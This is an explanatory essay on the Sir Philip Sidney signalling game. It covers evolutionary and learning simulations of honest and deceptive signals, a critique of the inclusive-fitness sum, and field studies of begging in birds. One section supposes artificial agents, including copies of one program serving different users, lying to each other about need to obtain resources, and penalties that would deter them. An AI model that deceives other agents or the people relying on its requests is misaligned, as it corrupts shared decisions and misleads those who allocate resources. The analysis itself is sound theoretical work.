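Biologists had already used genetic algorithms to search for outcomes that algebra might miss. A genetic algorithm is a computer search that imitates evolution by copying the successful strategies from a large set, then changing the copies through random mutation and by combining parts of different strategies. *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms* (Hamblin, 2007) applied a genetic algorithm to two well-known games. In the first, by the biologist Enquist, fighting animals can claim to be strong without the claim itself reducing their fitness. The second was Johnstone and Grafen's Sidney game with its minority of cheats.

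Hamblin found previously unknown solutions to both games, and the evolving populations did not always adopt the strategy that the mathematical analysis had predicted. When he varied the costs and benefits in the Sidney game, several other solutions appeared even though the conditions that guaranteed Johnstone and Grafen's solution still held. Hamblin and Hurd published this result in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?* It casts doubt on using the 1993 model as evidence that signals will be honest on average, since the model also permits other outcomes.

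Random starting populations contain many askers and responsive donors, which the ancestors of a signalling species may not have had. Harrington and colleagues instead started with populations in which 97% of signallers never asked and 97% of donors never gave, with 1% following each of the other strategies. For each type of equilibrium, they drew a million games in which it existed and ran each for 1,000 generations.

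Full honesty was the hardest outcome to reach from these silent starting points, followed by the hybrid. The inverted code, in which healthy signallers ask and needy ones stay quiet, was easier to reach than either, though it can exist only where *kd* is greater than *b* + *c*, so that healthy signallers would rather go without the resource. Kane and Zollman also ranked the hybrid as easier to reach than full honesty, but this advantage is only relative, and a population that starts out silent may well reach neither.

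Harrington and colleagues also tried populations of 100 and 1,000 individuals, but the cycles of honesty and deception that appeared in an infinite population did not appear properly. The selection method may be the reason. They used tournaments, in which the best individual in a small random group reproduces, and earlier work by Ficici and others had shown that such tournaments cannot settle on a mixture of strategies. Real animals don't reproduce by tournament, so the result is a better guide to this kind of computer model than to small populations in nature.

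In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick simulated 100 individuals that learned by trial and error instead of evolving. In their version of the game, a needy signaller without the resource dies, while a healthy one without it survives with probability 0.8. A donor that gives the resource away also survives with probability 0.8. When relatedness was 0.25 and asking reduced a signaller's chance of survival by a tenth, full honesty was not stable, but some communication emerged. Needy signallers nearly always asked, about half of the healthy ones did, and donors granted about 90% of requests.

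This resembles the hybrid equilibrium, but with different proportions. At the equilibrium for these payoffs, about 16% of healthy signallers lie and donors answer about 62% of requests. The learners lied and trusted more often than this, and they lied so often that a donor would have done better to ignore all requests. Partial honesty therefore seems to arise under more than one process of change, but the equilibrium does not reliably predict how much lying each process will produce.

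Catteeuw and Manderick's learners usually didn't reach full honesty where it was stable. Over most of that range, donors gave without being asked and signallers stayed silent, as did most of the learners in a later study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi. Honest requests never emerged where another equilibrium was better for at least one player and worse for neither, and they reliably emerged only in a narrow range where no such equilibrium existed.

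### How far to trust the size of a basin

A basin's size is the share of a model's starting populations that lead to a given outcome. To convert it into the probability that the outcome evolved in nature, we would need to know which costs, benefits and starting populations occur in nature, which nobody knows. Kane and Zollman treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for simplicity, so most of the costs they drew for honest signals were well above the minimum, where honest signalling is harder to establish. If calls in some species tend to cost only slightly more than the minimum, honest signalling would be more likely there than in a typical game from their sample.

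Which outcome evolves also depends on the rule for how populations change. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, compared two such rules in the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers know their own ability but employers do not, and a degree is harder for less able workers to earn. Wagner simplified the model to a few strategies and ran it under the replicator dynamics and then under best-response dynamics, in which a few players at a time switch to whatever works best against the current population.

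Populations circle the hybrid forever under the first rule, but spiral into it and stay there under the second. Wagner points out that a small change to the replicator dynamics can turn the circles into spirals leading inwards or outwards. The spiral leads outwards in an example from Harrington and colleagues, who updated their populations one generation at a time. Kane and Zollman also updated their populations in discrete steps, so some of those they counted as hybrids after 50,000 generations may have been slowly moving away from the mixture.

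The ranking of the outcomes was more robust than their exact behaviour. Under both of Wagner's rules, the hybrid attracted more starting populations than honesty did. It still did so when workers could choose between a cheap degree and one costly enough to support honesty, even though he set the costlier degree only 2.5% above the minimum needed for honesty. Bergstrom and colleagues were more cautious about the size of the advantage, describing the hybrid's basin of attraction as comparable with that of costly honesty.

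Mutation seems to help the hybrid. Kane and Zollman cite later work by Huttegger and Zollman in which the hybrid became more important once mutations were added to a similar game. This makes sense when the uninformed donor never gives, because mutation can then supply a silent population with donors that give when asked, and selection doesn't remove them. Once these donors exceed about 6% in the running example, needy signallers gain by making a low-cost request. For a request that costs 0.5, the threshold is 62.5%.

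Signaling is harder to evolve from a population that doesn't signal when need is so common that uninformed donors always give. Donors that give only when asked do badly, because nobody asks and their relatives go without. Selection does not remove mutants that give only when *not* asked, and these mutants make asking even less worthwhile.

Chance might also favour honesty over the hybrid in a species with two signals. Suppose signallers in the running example can choose between a request that lowers their fitness by 0.05 and one that lowers it by 0.11. In the hybrid, nobody sends the second request, so selection does not act on how donors would respond to it. If donors by chance became willing to answer it more than about 58% of the time, needy signallers would gain by switching to it. Healthy signallers would not follow, because a lie is worth at most 0.1 to them, so requests would become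 fully honest.

In this example, chance could turn a hybrid system into an honest one more easily than the reverse. Needy signallers would give up an honest high-cost request for the low-cost one only if about 93% of donors answered the low-cost one. But healthy signallers would start sending it once 50% of donors answered it, and selection would then act against those donors. Kane and Zollman could not show this with their simulations, which did not include chance, and they name drift as a subject for further work.

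Spatial structure can also affect which outcome evolves. Huttegger and Zollman describe simulations of Lewis's game in which individuals interacted only with their neighbours. Every run ended with neighbouring patches using two opposite codes, which the standard analysis of a well-mixed population would never predict. Small populations that changed partly by chance sometimes moved from silence to signalling, but not always.

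No general theory lets us skip these details. In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) describe where such processes end up as one of the most fundamental open questions in game theory. They constructed counterexamples to an earlier conjecture that each long-run outcome of the replicator dynamics corresponds to exactly one closed group of strategies in a diagram of the players' preferences. For a game as small as Maynard Smith's, simulation remains the practical method, and its results apply to the rule and starting populations used.

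When Kane and Zollman wrote, it was also unknown whether hybrids exist in models where need and signals vary continuously. Every model that contained one had a fixed list of states, signals and responses. Kane and Zollman suggest that thresholds make many biological situations discrete in practice, as when an animal either mates or doesn't. A parent bird deciding how much food to give each chick may be closer to the continuous case.

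Observation could settle some questions that simulations cannot. Bergstrom and colleagues propose experiments to distinguish partial honesty from costly honesty, and *Communication without common interest* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in a laboratory can communicate partially when signal costs are too low for full honesty. In the field, a hybrid could easily be mistaken for a noisy honest system, because needy animals ask more often than healthy ones in both. Bergstrom and colleagues therefore suggest looking for variation that need does not explain. In a hybrid, equally healthy signallers should differ in whether they ask, and donors that hear the same request should differ in whether they respond.

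## Learning agents with partly shared goals

In the calculations so far, each player adds *k* times the other's payoff to its own. For relatives, this sum is a simplification because it leaves out the fact that shared genes can also make them behave alike. With artificial agents, a developer can completely separate shared interests from similar behavior, either by rewarding one agent for the success of a quite different one, or by running two copies of one program and rewarding each only for its own results.

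### A stake and a correlation

A stake is part of what a player is trying to achieve, and it stays the same whatever kind of partner the player meets.

A correlation concerns who meets whom. If brothers tend to inherit the same strategy, an honest animal will meet honest partners more often than a dishonest one does, and it can benefit from this without having any stake in them. Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, defines relatedness as a correlation of this kind, equal to the probability that an animal's partner has a trait if the animal has it, minus the probability that the partner has it if the animal doesn't. If honest animals have honest partners 60% of the time and dishonest animals have them 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. Here *r* denotes this correlation and *k* denotes the stake.

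When encounters are correlated, theorists have to calculate how well a strategy does from the partners its carriers meet, rather than those the average animal meets. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, borrows this method from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory calculates an act's expected value using probabilities conditional on the act.

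### Where the usual sum counts twice

Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness differs from the sum that most signalling models use. As Rubin explains, Hamilton started with an animal's offspring, subtracted those it owed to other animals' behaviour, and added the offspring it had caused others to have, multiplied by relatedness (*r*). The usual sum omits this subtraction and is everything the animal gets plus *r* times everything its partner gets.

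Suppose that a helper loses 1 and its partner gains 2, and that two helpers with a relatedness of 0.5 meet. Each gains 2 and loses 1, for a net gain of 1. The usual sum gives a helper 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Hamilton's method gives −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, because it leaves out the help that the animal received. The partner is already credited with giving that help, so the usual sum counts it twice.

Biologists have known about this since the late 1970s. In 1978, Maynard Smith used the sum to study relatives who compete for food in the Hawk–Dove game, in which hawks fight and doves share. A year later, Grafen showed that the answer was wrong for a population with a mix of hawks and doves, though right for one in which every animal sometimes plays hawk and sometimes dove. Maynard Smith and Hines replied that in games like this the sum still gives necessary, though not sufficient, conditions for an equilibrium.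 Maynard Smith and Grafen both later used the sum in the Sidney game.

Bruner and Rubin (2020), in *Inclusive Fitness and the Problem of Honest Communication*, tested the shortcut in the Sidney game, the case that had made it popular. Their model counts an animal's actual offspring, including those it owes to its partner, and lets the partner's strategy be correlated with its own. They argue that biologists who rely on the sum have misunderstood what it means for two organisms to be related. Rubin later wrote, in summary, that using the sum can lead to badly wrong predictions of how likely each evolutionary outcome is.

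### The game with correlated strategies

The running example shows how this can happen. Let *a* be 1, *b* 0.3 and *d* 0.4, and let a request cost 0.11, just above the minimum honest cost for full siblings. Each animal is the signaller in half of its encounters and the donor in the other half, and it inherits its plans for both roles together. With probability *r*, its partner has the same two plans. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. Each animal has a stake only in its own payoff.

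In an honest population, a rare mutant that always asks for help gains *b* − *c* whenever it is healthy. But some of its partners are mutants too, and when it is the donor, it loses *d* to their false requests. Lying is therefore advantageous only if *b* − *c* is larger than *rd*. A mutant donor that never gives saves *d*, but partners with the same mutation refuse some of its own requests, so refusing is advantageous only if *d* is larger than *ra*. Both are the old conditions with *r* in place of *k*.

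The methods disagree about a mutant that does both:

| Mutant in an honest population | Gain according to the usual sum | Gain when strategies are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| always asks | (1 − *m*)(*b* − *kd* − *c*) | (1 − *m*)(*b* − *rd* − *c*) |
| never gives | *m*(*d* − *ka*) | *m*(*d* − *ra*) |
| always asks and never gives | the two gains above, added together | the two gains above, added together, plus *r*(1 − *m*)(*d* − *b*) |

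The extra term comes from encounters between two such mutants. When a healthy one asks, the other refuses, so the asker loses *b* and the donor saves *d*. If *d* is larger than *b*, the pair does better than two liars who grant each other's requests.

With *r* at 0.5, this mutant can invade the honest population if fewer than two sevenths of signallers are needy. When a fifth are needy, honest animals average 0.829 and the mutant averages 0.835. Under the usual sum, with *k* at 0.5, the mutant does worse however common need is. The sum is correct that neither of the mutant's two changes helps by itself, but it doesn't show that they help together. Hines and Maynard Smith had conceded this weakness in 1979. The probability of being needy also matters here, although it drops out of the usual stability conditions.

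Correlation makes an even larger difference to how honest signalling starts. Take a population in which nobody asks and nobody gives. According to the usual sum, asking at a cost of 0.11 begins to pay only when about 14% of donors respond. But if strategies are correlated, half of the partners of a rare honest animal are honest as well. It gains

*m*[*r*(*a* − *d*) − *c*],

which is positive whenever a request costs less than 0.3. Honest requests that cost between 0.11 and 0.3 can therefore spread from a single family, without waiting for chance to supply responsive donors. If need is rare, though, they may not last. At a cost of 0.11, with a fifth of signallers needy, mutants that always ask and never give can invade the honest population, silent animals that never give can invade the mutants, and honest animals can invade the silent ones.

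Honest signalling can also spread when it makes everyone worse off. Suppose that nine tenths of signallers are needy and that everyone in the population stays silent and always gives. Each animal's average payoff is 0.80. A rare honest animal averages 0.853, partly because it gives only when its partner signals, so it keeps the resource whenever it meets a silent one. Once everyone is honest, the average falls to 0.756.

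These results depend on animals inheriting their plans for asking and giving together. If separate genes control the two, sexual reproduction will keep breaking up the combinations, and a gene for asking alone still does badly among donors that never give. Correlation may therefore do less to help honest signalling get started in birds than in organisms that reproduce asexually.

Rubin argues that double counting can occur even though chicks beg and parents feed, because animals usually take both roles during their lives. A parent bird was once a chick, and if it begged dishonestly then, its own chicks are more likely to do the same. She accepts that the shortcut is adequate in some cases, such as when a gene rarely affects behaviour. An animal acting on the gene will then seldom have a partner that is also acting on it, so the double counting almost disappears.

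Despite this criticism, the thresholds in the earlier sections are still valid as tests of one change at a time. The sizes of the basins of attraction are less reliable when the model describes relatives, because they depend on how strategies do against every mixture of partners. The sizes are still reliable for players who actually have a stake in each other and meet at random.

### Agents that learned the game by trial and error

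A learning program can have that kind of stake. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had pairs of artificial agents play the Sidney game and rewarded each with its inclusive fitness, calculated as the usual sum. The agents learn to increase this sum itself, so it is not a shortcut for them. Bruner and Rubin's objection applies only if each round stands for a generation of related animals, which is one of the interpretations Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest.

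The agents used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. An agent keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for each action in each situation. After taking an action and receiving a reward *R*, it changes the estimate to

*Q* + *α*(*R* + *γQ*′ − *Q*),

where *Q*′ is the value of the best action in the next situation. The learning rate, *α*, determines how far the estimate moves, and the discount rate, *γ*, determines how much the future counts. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi got the results they expected most often with *α* at 0.9 and *γ* at 0.1, so that each new experience almost replaces the old estimate and the agent cares mainly about its next reward.

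Signallers could stay silent, send a weak signal that cost 0.25 or send a strong one that cost 0.75. Donors could give or keep. Each pair played 500 rounds, choosing at random for the first 50 and then increasingly following their tables. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran 1,000 pairs for each of three sets of values. In all three, a needy signaller without the resource dies, so *a* is 1. The last two columns show how often agents learned the strategy Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had predicted.

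| *k* | *b* | *d* | *d*/*k* | Signaller never asks | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 83.3% | always keeps: 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 46.1% | always gives: 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 82.4% | always gives: 48.2% |

The predicted strategy was the most common in every case, although two of the six figures are below 50%. In the third set, another 38.5% of donors alternated between giving and keeping.

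Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute the third set's weaker result to values close to the threshold for giving. Relatedness (*k*) in this set is 0.9, far above the 0.2 above which a donor prefers to give to a healthy partner. But giving to a healthy partner raises the donor's reward by only 0.175, compared with 0.62 in the second set, and a small difference is harder to learn.

The 46.1% in the second set is more surprising, because a signaller gets 0.25 more from silence than from a weak signal if the donor gives either way. The learning schedule may explain it. With a learning rate of 0.9, one refusal during the random rounds can make silence look much worse than signalling. After round 50, the chance of a random choice is 2 divided by the number of rounds played, or about five random choices in the remaining 450 rounds. An agent that undervalued silence would therefore have had few chances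 to correct its estimate. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also suspect that the random phase was too short.

### Could these agents have learned to be honest?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. Their experiment can't support this, because a request could not have been useful with any of the three sets of values.

Information about need is useful to a donor only when *a* > *d*/*k* > *b*. In the first set, *d*/*k* is larger than *a*, so a donor does best to refuse even a dying partner. In the other two, *d*/*k* is smaller than *b*, so a donor does best to give to everyone. Knowing its partner's state for certain would therefore not change a donor's behavior in any of the three sets.

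Such values are common but far from universal. If *a* is 1 and *b*, *d* and *k* are equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, a donor would refuse everyone in half of games, help everyone in a quarter, and want to know the signaller's state in the remaining quarter. If every frequency of need is also equally likely, an uninformed donor prefers to give in only three eighths of games, although Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi write that silence with unconditional giving is the stable outcome for most possible values.

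Their design would have prevented honest signalling even with better values. Honest signalling means asking when needy and not when healthy, but in any one run the signaller was either always needy or always healthy, so no agent experienced both states. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi justify this by citing Maynard Smith's result that the probability of being needy doesn't affect stability, but that result assumes that both kinds of signaller exist.

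The donor had a similar limitation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi write that it sees the signal before it acts, yet they define the situation it learns from as the two players' actions in the previous round. If so, a donor could learn to give after a round in which its partner had asked, but not in response to the present request. They present freedom from a fixed list of strategies as the main advantage of reinforcement learning, but here the agents' memory ruled out the honest pair of strategies, which every fixed list in the earlier studies had included.

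A donor did not need requests anyway. Its reward included *k* times its partner's payoff, so the donor could tell from its reward how much a refusal had hurt the partner. Since the partner's state never changed during a run, the donor could learn from experience whether giving earned it more reward than refusing.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue theoretically that asking always lowers the signaller's payoff if the donor's action is held constant. This is true, but a signaller asks in order to change the donor's action. In their second set, sending the weak signal would raise a needy signaller's inclusive fitness by 0.67 if the donor gave only when asked.

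The agents did learn to avoid costly signals that had no use, and to give or keep the resource as a donor should when it doesn't know the recipient's need. They often reached the outcome in which donors always give, which is an equilibrium. Catteeuw and Manderick's simulations are better evidence that honest signaling is hard to learn.

A fairer test would draw the signaller's state afresh each round, show it to the signaller, and let the donor's choice depend on the current request. It could use the values from the running example, with *k* and *m* at 0.5. The weak signal's cost of 0.25 would then be high enough to keep requests honest and low enough for needy signallers to use it. But that is more than twice the minimum cost needed for honesty, and the donor would average 1.163, slightly less than the 1.175 it gets when nobody signals. Honest signalling would have a better chance with a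 signal cost just over 0.1.

### Copies of one program

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that the question of deception also arises between artificial agents whose interests only partly agree. They describe getting such agents to help each other in social dilemmas as an open problem. The Sidney game suggests some answers, though these are inferences from the model and not experimental results.

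Suppose a developer chooses one policy, covering both roles, and installs it in two agents. Each agent is equally likely to be the signaller or the donor, and its reward is only its own payoff. A policy's expected reward is then half the signaller's expected payoff plus half the donor's, so the policy with the highest expected reward is the one that maximises the expected sum of the two payoffs, just as if *k* were 1.

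In the running example, half of all signallers are needy. If agents request honestly and requesting doesn't reduce their success, average success is 0.825 per agent, compared with 0.80 if donors always give and 0.675 if they never give. The developer would therefore choose honest requests, even though each agent is rewarded only for its own success.

This works because the developer judges the policy as a whole. Two copies of the same program would still behave like selfish, unrelated players if training adjusted the signaller's behaviour using only the signaller's reward, and the donor's using only the donor's. The program would learn to ask whenever asking raised the signaller's reward, and to keep the resource whenever keeping it raised the donor's.

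The timing of the agent's choice also matters. Before it knows its role, it expects any habit of lying as a signaller to hurt it as a donor. Once it knows that it is a healthy signaller in its only encounter, and that the donor gives when asked, a lie that carries no penalty gains it 0.3. An agent that reconsiders a policy of honesty at that point will abandon it.

Suppose that the two copies work for different people. One controls some computing time, and the other can ask for it on behalf of its own user. The copies may reason identically, but they have different goals, and each chooses after learning its role. Their common origin gives neither a reason to care about the other's user, except to the extent that the users' aims overlap. If that overlap is one half, a healthy signaller still gains 0.1 by lying with a costless signal, as it would with a full sibling. If there is no overlap,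 the donor has no reason to give.

Some agents may have both a stake and a correlation, for instance if a company runs many copies of one program, gives each a partial interest in the others' success, and replaces whole policies that perform badly. Suppose again that roles are equally likely and that each partner has the same policy with probability *r*. Adding up a liar's gains and losses in both roles shows that lying pays only if *b* − *c* is larger than *d* multiplied by

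(*k* + *r*)/(1 + *kr*).

This fraction also replaces *k* in the donor's condition. If *k* and *r* are both one half, the fraction is 0.8, and at that value a free request can be honest in the running example. If either is 1, the fraction is 1, and the agents behave like clones. As before, these conditions cover only one change at a time, so a policy that both lies and refuses may still succeed where need is rare.

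### Stakes that developers can choose

Two siblings are usually equally related to each other, but a developer can give two agents different stakes. The signaller's stake determines whether it will lie, and the donor's determines whether it will help. In the running example, with free requests, the signaller's stake has to be above 0.75, while the donor's only has to be above 0.4. A developer who could raise just one agent's stake from one half would do better to raise the signaller's.

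When a developer can't control the stakes, as when the agents belong to different companies, a penalty for false requests could have the same effect. With both stakes at one half, any penalty above 0.1 would deter a healthy signaller that was sure to be caught. If only half of false requests were detected, the penalty would have to be above 0.2. Honest agents would not be penalized unless the checker made mistakes.

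## Begging in birds and other animals

Biologists cannot set a wild chick's stake in its family or penalise it for a false request, so they have to infer from the behaviour of chicks and parents which outcome of the game they are observing. The models predict that needier chicks will beg harder and that parents will feed the chicks that do. They also predict that begging will be more costly or less informative where a chick is less closely related to its parents' other young.

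### Hunger and begging

Researchers usually test whether begging signals hunger by keeping food from a chick for a while and then recording how it begs. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, compiled the results for many bird species. Hungrier chicks begged in more intense postures in 32 of 33 studies and called more in 24 of 27.

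Begging correlates with need, so chicks don't beg regardless of need. But the correlation is consistent with nearly every other outcome of the game, including those in which chicks with different levels of need share a signal and hybrids in which some full chicks beg as if they were hungry.

To separate these possibilities, biologists need to know how much a parent can learn from begging. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido measured this in the spotless starling, a songbird, using nest boxes in central Spain. They filmed 24 wild broods of six-day-old chicks, recorded 934 feedings, and scored each chick's posture from 0 (not begging) to 4 (fully stretched). They then calculated how much the display reduced uncertainty about the time since a chick last ate, on a scale from 0% for a useless signal to 100% for a perfect one.

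Posture scored about 2.5%, and combining it with the order in which chicks began to beg raised the score to between 3.3% and 4.1%. Chicks at different posture levels had often gone without food for similar lengths of time, with an average overlap of 76% between any two levels.

The scores may have been low partly because the filming took place during the morning rush, when a chick ate about every 17 minutes and few were very hungry. In a laboratory experiment that covered a wider range of hunger, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido took two chicks from each of 25 nests and played them a recorded parental call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The share of displays that included a full stretch rose from 19% to 36% and then 48%. But chicks typically went straight to their highest posture and then sank back through the lower ones, so a half-stretched chick was usually relaxing, not moderately hungry.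 Posture distinguished very hungry chicks from recently fed ones but was little help in identifying those in between.

(Some measures of timing scored much higher in the laboratory, from 42% to almost 100%, although hunger explained at most 6.4% of the variation in them. The high scores probably come from dividing a few hundred displays into very narrow categories.)

These results are evidence against a separating equilibrium in which every level of hunger has its own posture. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido think it fits better if several levels of hunger share a signal, or that begging serves mainly to attract a parent's attention. The data don't rule out a hybrid equilibrium, in which equally hungry chicks differ in whether they beg. Individual starlings differed in how strongly their begging changed with hunger, but differences in health or temperament could also explain this.

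### How parents respond

In *Nestling American robins compete with siblings by begging*, Smith and Montgomerie prevented parents from feeding part of their brood to test both the chicks' begging and the parents' response. The hungry chicks begged more intensely and afterwards received more food.

Wild starling parents also favoured chicks that begged, but they decided quickly, handing over food after about four seconds on average, while a full display in the laboratory lasted 13 seconds. They preferred the chick that begged first, whatever its posture, and stretching higher mainly helped chicks that started later. Heavier chicks and those in a better position in the nest also did well. The parent made only one feeding on 94% of visits, so it only needed to pick a chick and didn't have to measure each one's hunger.

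Hen harrier chicks signal their hunger to their father through their mother. The male rarely visits the nest, and the female begs when he brings food. Redpath, Thompson and Amar (2017) watched 42 nests in Scotland and concluded, in *Female begging calls reflect nutritional need of nestlings in the hen harrier*, that her calls expressed the chicks' hunger rather than her own. Both parents are equally related to their chicks, so they should mostly agree about whether a starving chick needs food, though each may prefer that the other hunt for it.

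Other parents ignore begging. Caro, Griffin and colleagues combined 306 studies of 143 species in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (2016). In 17 of the 61 species with suitable data, parents did not favour the chicks that begged most. Hoopoe mothers sometimes push food into the beaks of large, silent chicks while smaller ones beg beside them. Parents preferred to feed smaller chicks in only 2 of 120 species.

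Caro and colleagues found that the difference depends on food. Chicks in poor condition beg more in species that usually raise the whole brood, but begging has no general relationship with long-term condition in species that often lose some chicks to starvation. When environmental conditions are poor, parents also respond less to begging and rely more on body size or on features such as mouth colour, which may indicate a chick's quality.

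This does not contradict the deprivation experiments, because Caro and colleagues excluded studies of short-term hunger. It can also fit the Sidney game, where need is what a signaller loses by going without the resource. A chick that will die anyway loses nothing by missing a meal, so a parent that passes over the weakest chick may be giving to the one with the greatest need in this sense. Another explanation is that every chick is hungry in a bad year, so they all beg alike and a parent can't learn much from their begging. Both explanations predict that parents will ignore begging, and Caro and colleagues' data can't distinguish between them.

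Parents of one species may also respond differently to begging as conditions change. In *Parental control*, a preprint on great tits, Caro, Velasco and colleagues attribute this flexibility to ecology. If they are right, two studies of the same species could disagree simply because food was scarcer in one of them.

### Several chicks and one meal

The Sidney game has one signaller, but most of these nests have several. When a parent has already caught an insect, the main loss from feeding one chick is that another goes without. The nestmate's loss then takes the place of *d*. Because the parent is equally related to both chicks, it wants to feed the needier one.

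Suppose that two full siblings are each equally likely to be needy, losing 1 without the insect, or healthy, losing 0.3. Asking is free. The parent feeds a chick that asks, choosing at random if both do or neither does. Here is what a healthy chick gains by lying to the parent when its sibling is honest:

- If the sibling is healthy, the liar's chance of eating rises from one half to certainty. It values the insect at 0.3 and its sibling's loss at 0.15, so the lie is worth 0.075.
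- If the sibling is needy, the liar's chance rises from zero to one half. It values the insect at 0.3 and its sibling's loss at 0.5, so the lie costs it 0.1.

A liar loses 0.0125 on average, so requests can stay honest even when they have no signal cost. In the two-player example, the same relatedness required a signal cost of 0.1. More generally, a chick gains by lying only if *b* is larger than *k* times the nestmate's average loss. The frequency of need therefore matters here, although it does not appear in the two-player conditions. With these numbers, a chick gains by lying when fewer than three in seven chicks are needy.

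Competition between chicks also plays an important role in more complete models. Godfray extended his begging model to two chicks in 1995 and found that each chick's begging should depend on its nestmate's condition as well as its own. Johnstone linked competition among chicks to a lower cost of honesty in a 1999 model. Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues found in 1996 that an equilibrium without signalling can exist alongside the signalling one when siblings compete, as it does in the two-player game.

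In some species, chicks seem to respond to one another's begging. When Smith and Montgomerie kept food from some robin chicks, the siblings that were still fed begged harder too. In *Need and nestmates affect begging in tree swallows* (1998), Leonard and Horn found that nestmates' begging appeared to affect a chick's begging independently of the chick's own need, a result they considered consistent with signalling models. In some other species, nestmates' begging makes no apparent difference.

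A scramble, in which competition among nestmates escalates begging, could produce the same reactions. Neuenschwander, Brinkhof and colleagues describe this alternative in *Brood size, sibling competition, and the cost of begging in great tits*. In the simplest version, the parent doesn't assess need and feeds whichever chick is easiest to reach or notice. Hungrier chicks still beg harder, because they have more to gain by winning, and they get more food, so the deprivation experiments can't distinguish a scramble from an honest signal. The hoopoe mothers that seek out silent chicks clearly don't fit this simple version, but starling parents that feed the first chick to gape might.

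Comparisons between broods and species suggest that competition makes begging more intense and less closely tied to need. In *Brood size and begging intensity in nestling birds*, Leonard, Horn and colleagues filmed tree swallows over two years and found more intense begging in larger broods, although the chicks' average weight did not differ. In *Sibling Competition and Conspicuousness of Nestling Gapes in Altricial Birds*, Soler and Avilés (2010) found that chicks were more conspicuous in species where more of the brood tends to die, but not in species with larger clutches.

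Caro, West and Griffin provide the broadest evidence in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* (2016), which uses data from 60 species. They measured honesty by how closely begging correlated with a measure of need, such as hunger. Begging was less honest when chicks had nestmates and when their parents were likely to breed again. A University of Oxford press release, *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016), reports that the study drew on 108 earlier studies. Long-lived seabirds such as albatrosses were among the most honest species, and blackbirds and great tits were among the least.

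The effect of nestmates conflicts with the two-chick calculation, in which competition makes lying less attractive. One possible explanation is that parents don't choose freely among their chicks. But a weaker correlation between begging and hunger does not necessarily mean more lying. In Godfray's two-chick model, a chick's begging partly reflects its nestmate's condition, so it would match the chick's own hunger less closely even if every chick signaled honestly. Researchers would need to measure the hunger of the whole brood and test whether it explains the variation that looks like dishonesty.

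### Relatedness

A mother is equally related to all her chicks, whoever their fathers are, but how much a chick loses when she has less food for the others depends on its relatedness to them. That relatedness is one half for full siblings and one quarter for chicks with different fathers. The chick of a brood parasite, a bird that lays its eggs in other species' nests, is usually unrelated to the host family and so has no genetic stake in the other chicks' survival.

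The rival models predict different outcomes as the chick's stake falls. The table uses the running example, with the parent's stake fixed at one half and half of all chicks needy. The hybrid columns use a begging cost of 0.05.

| Chick's stake | Minimum honest cost | Hybrid: healthy chicks that ask | Hybrid: requests that parents answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 40% | 25% |
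| 0 | 0.30 | 40% | 17% |

If begging is honest because it reduces a chick's fitness, it should reduce fitness more at lower relatedness but stay just as informative. If begging doesn't reduce fitness and chicks with different levels of need give the same signal, it should become less informative as relatedness falls. In a hybrid equilibrium, where some healthy chicks also beg, begging should stay equally informative because the share of healthy chicks that beg depends on the parent's stake, not the chick's, but parents should respond less.

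Briskie, Naugler and Leech compared bird species in *Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness* (1994) and found that nestlings begged more loudly where mixed paternity made nestmates less closely related. They concluded that more intense begging can evolve whenever promiscuity or brood parasitism lowers relatedness in the nest. This fits costly honest signaling if louder calls reduce a chick's fitness more. It also fits a scramble for food in which chicks hold back less when the nestmates who lose out are more distant relatives. Loudness alone does not show how much parents learn from begging.

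Brood parasites are the extreme case because their chicks are unrelated to the adults that feed them, and also to their nestmates unless a second parasite has laid in the same nest (Dearborn and Lichtenstein, 2002). An ordinary chick that takes too much food loses inclusive fitness because its siblings get too little or its parents raise fewer young later (Lichtenstein and Dearborn, 2004), but a parasite avoids this loss.

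Parasitic chicks beg harder than non-parasitic ones. Chicks of the brown-headed cowbird, a North American parasite, respond faster, beg for longer, stretch higher, and call more loudly and more often, according to Rivers's (2013) summary of earlier studies. But this may be because a cowbird chick needs more food than its nestmates, or has to exaggerate to get a foster parent of another species to respond. The host's behaviour also falls outside the Sidney game, because a donor that knew it had no stake in the chick's survival would never give. The host presumably responds as if the chick were its own.

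Caro and colleagues also reported that chicks were less honest in species where death or divorce made their parents less likely to breed together again, which makes future siblings more likely to be half-siblings. Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, objected that divorce should not be included. Separated parents each produce a set of half-siblings, and two sets at a relatedness of one quarter are worth as much to a chick as one set of full siblings at one half.

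This is correct for the total value of future siblings, but a chick's incentive to exaggerate depends on how much it loses when its extra food reduces their number. Suppose feeding a greedy chick means its mother has one fewer offspring in the future. The chick loses one half if that offspring would have been a full sibling, and one quarter if the mother has changed mates. The same applies if its father has one fewer offspring. Divorce therefore lowers the chick's stake in the Sidney game's sense, as Caro and colleagues assumed.

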